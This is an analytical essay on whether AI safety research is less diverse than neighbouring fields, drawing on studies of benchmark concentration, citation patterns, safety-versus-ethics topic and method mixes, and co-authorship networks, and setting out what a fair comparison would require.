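Machine-learning researchers usually test a method on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined which datasets these researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets and tasks, and divided the papers into 133 communities by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets.

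Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if it uses only one. By 2020 the median community had a Gini of 0.60. With the small-sample correction they applied, a community with four datasets would also score 0.60 if one dataset accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for community size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years. The rise was smaller in natural language processing, which also borrowed fewer datasets from other tasks.

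In more than half of computer vision communities, at least 72% of papers' dataset choices were borrowed from another task. Only about 7% of papers on generating images tested their methods on datasets made for that task. Just 12 institutions created the datasets behind more than half of all dataset uses.

Koch and colleagues accept some of this concentration, because researchers need common tests to compare their methods and large datasets are expensive to make. But a community that relies on a few datasets can mistake progress on those datasets for progress on the problem. Four of the eight main face recognition datasets were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and one of the four was later withdrawn over privacy violations.

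Heavy concentration is therefore normal in machine learning, at least in the choice of benchmarks. But the Gini of 0.60 for datasets can't be fairly compared with the 0.76 for the 19 safety topics in Silva and Oduro's conference data, because topics and datasets are different kinds of category and the coefficient is sensitive to tiny categories. Dropping the three smallest topics, which have four papers between them, lowers the 0.76 to 0.72. A fair test would count how often safety researchers use each of their own benchmarks.

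Fields can also concentrate on a few famous papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It argues that when too many papers come out at once, readers relate them to work they already know, and new ideas crowd each other out before any can gain a following.

Their results fit this account. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 44% to just over 20%. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers also changes less from year to year as a field grows, with a predicted correlation between consecutive years of 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupt earlier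 work instead of building on it falls from 49% to 13%.

Age could explain some of this, since large fields tend to be old, but Chu and Evans still found that size had an effect after accounting for the passage of time. They acknowledge they cannot rule out every other cause.

Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in their data. Safety, with 1,282 papers at ten leading conferences in 2025, is closer to the small end of the range. If only size mattered, its list of most cited papers should change faster than the list for AI as a whole. That prediction is rough, because safety researchers also cite the wider machine-learning literature and their field is growing very fast. A settled list of famous papers also doesn't imply a narrow set of topics, since researchers can all cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and then study five different problems. But the worry that safety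 researchers have all read the same few authors is as much about the famous papers as the topics, and citation data could test it directly.

### Safety beside ethics

Silva and Oduro made the only detailed comparison between AI safety and a neighbouring field, AI ethics. They sorted 4,226 ethics papers into seven groups, using the same method and the same ten conferences as for the 2,182 safety papers.

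| Group of ethics topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% |
| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% |
| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% |
| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% |

The mix of ethics research barely changed between 2020 and 2025. Fairness stayed near 40% and privacy near 22%, although the number of ethics papers per year nearly quadrupled. The mix of safety research changed a great deal, as work on attacks, training and safeguards overtook interpretability. This difference doesn't show which field is more diverse, because a stable mix can be narrow or broad.

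Silva and Oduro divided the seven safety groups into 19 topics and the seven ethics groups into 20. Their counts are enough to calculate an effective number of either groups or topics.

| Effective number | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Of groups, by the concentration index | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Of groups, by entropy | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Of topics, by the concentration index | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Of topics, by entropy | 6.9 | 10.5 |

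Safety is slightly more diverse than ethics by group but much less diverse by topic. The ranking changes because Silva and Oduro divided the largest group in each field differently. They split fairness, the largest group in ethics, into three sizeable topics: unfair decisions about people, stereotypes and other harmful portrayals, and systems that work worse for some groups of people. They put 761 papers on interpretability, the largest group in safety, in one topic and only 18 in another.

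That choice may suit a study of harm to people, but it determines which field looks more diverse. Splitting the 761 interpretability papers into three topics, in the same proportions as fairness, would raise the effective number of safety topics from 4.9 to 7.6, just above the figure for ethics. Such a split is plausible, since Arb Research found 14 agendas in roughly the same area. Merging the three fairness topics into one would lower the ethics figure from 7.3 to 4.2. We therefore can't tell from these counts which field is more diverse.

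The two fields differ much more clearly in their methods. A paper can have several labels, so the percentages in this table do not add up to 100.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
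| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Nearly all safety papers score models automatically, and very few use evidence from people or from systems in real use. This is the study's best evidence that safety research is uniform in some respect. If automated scores poorly predicted how models behave outside the laboratory, most of the field would miss the same problems.

Safety papers' reliance on automated metrics is not evidence that safety is more uniform than the rest of machine learning. Koch and colleagues describe benchmarking as the dominant way of evaluating research throughout the field, so an ordinary computer vision paper would very probably rely on automated metrics too. Silva and Oduro coded methods only for safety and ethics, and ethics may be the unusual field. It draws on law, philosophy and social science, and about a third of its papers appear at three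 specialist conferences, while 97% of safety papers appear at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where automated scores are expected.

The choice of conference also affects the mix of topics. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of ethics papers are about privacy. If privacy made up exactly half, the effective number of ethics groups there could be at most 3.4, even if the other six groups were equal in size. Part of the variety in ethics research therefore comes from the field having its own conferences. A fairer comparison would use safety and ethics papers from the same conferences.

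Silva and Oduro are concerned with whose harm researchers study. They found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that no safety paper names Black communities. They point out that some of the gap arises because their definitions class most work on social bias as ethics. But the 11% share did not rise as safety research grew, and they see this as a sign that the field's idea of catastrophe is too narrow. Calculating an effective number of topics would not reveal this kind of omission, because topics that nobody studies don't affect the result.

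### Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers tend to work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

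They scored each paper by its share of safety keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. Each author's score combines the scores of their papers. The network includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have co-written a paper.

In this network, 83.1% of ties are between people in the same community. The percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for each side imply that about 47% of ties join two safety researchers, 36% join two ethics researchers and 17% join one of each. If researchers chose partners at random and each side kept the same number of ties, about 51% of ties would be within a community.

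The method probably exaggerates the separation because it labels authors using the same papers that create the ties between them. Writing a safety paper together makes both authors look more like safety researchers, so some agreement between co-authors' labels is automatic. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this automatic agreement along with any real preference for similar co-authors, so the test can't distinguish the two.

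Second, by Roytburg and Miller's count, 51% of the authors in the network have done both safety and ethics work, while 27% have done only safety and 22% only ethics. Yet the reported percentages fit together exactly if there are only two communities, so the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors.

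The two communities are also less connected through chains of co-authors than they would be by chance. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller add that the links depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure is 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence arises because a few people across the whole network write with a great many others, not because of the divide between safety and ethics.

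Even a perfect measurement of the divide between safety and ethics researchers would not show whether safety research is uniform. If 100 safety researchers never wrote papers with anyone from ethics, the divide would measure the same whether they all worked on one agenda or were spread evenly across 20.

Separation between AI safety and the rest of machine learning can increase diversity when the two are counted as one field. Groups that use different methods and seldom meet are likely to have different ideas, and a measure that includes the distances between ideas would reflect that. Separation may reduce diversity within safety, because an insular community is more likely to share assumptions, but only evidence about the ideas themselves could show whether this has happened.

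Someone could apply the co-authorship method within safety, using labels such as interpretability, red-teaming and agent foundations instead of safety and ethics. The network would then show whether the agendas have separate groups of researchers or the same few hundred people move between them.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use one collection of papers for all the subfields, such as Silva and Oduro's 69,290 conference papers, which include safety and most of machine learning. It would compare safety with other subfields, like reinforcement learning, privacy or machine translation, rather than with machine learning as a whole, which is bound to cover more subjects than one of its parts. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) ranks machine-learning conferences and journals by their effective number of topics. Broad venues rank near the top, one of them with 19.3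 topics, and almost all of those at the bottom specialise in neural networks or information retrieval, so a low score for a specialist field would be unsurprising.

Safety needs to be compared with several subfields, since a gap between safety and one other field could mean that either is unusual. The papers in each field should also be selected in the same way. If a researcher finds safety papers by searching for a short list of keywords and reinforcement-learning papers by reading abstracts, the safety papers will look more alike simply because they all contain the keywords.

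Topics must be defined at the same level of detail in every subfield. Separate lists of topics for each field don't ensure this, as the reversal between safety and ethics shows. A single topic model fitted to all the papers would avoid the problem, as would comparing random pairs of papers within each subfield, which needs no categories. The resulting effective numbers would depend on the measure of similarity, so the order of the subfields would be more informative than the values. Stock phrases would have to be removed from the papers first, as the study of the health sciences found.

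Samples should be equal in size because small samples can miss rare topics. In a subfield with 50 equally common topics, a sample of 34 papers, the number of safety papers in 2020, would typically give an effective number of about 20 topics by the concentration index. A sample of 1,282 papers, the number in 2025, would give about 48. Comparing the raw figures would make the subfield's diversity appear to have more than doubled, even though its mix of topics had not changed.

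The samples should also come from the same years. About 59% of the safety papers date from 2025, compared with 29% of all the papers in the collection. A subfield whose papers are spread over six years would look more varied simply because it includes topics that have since gone out of fashion. Safety has 1,862 papers from 2024 and 2025, enough to draw repeated samples of 1,000, as Klinger and colleagues did. If another subfield had too few papers for that, every sample would have to be smaller.

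Counting only conference papers would still understate safety's diversity, because they contain so little agent foundations work. A second version could add Alignment Forum posts, but to be fair it would also have to add informal work from the other subfields, such as workshop papers and technical blog posts. That work is much harder to collect, because few other subfields have a single site where people post unfinished ideas.
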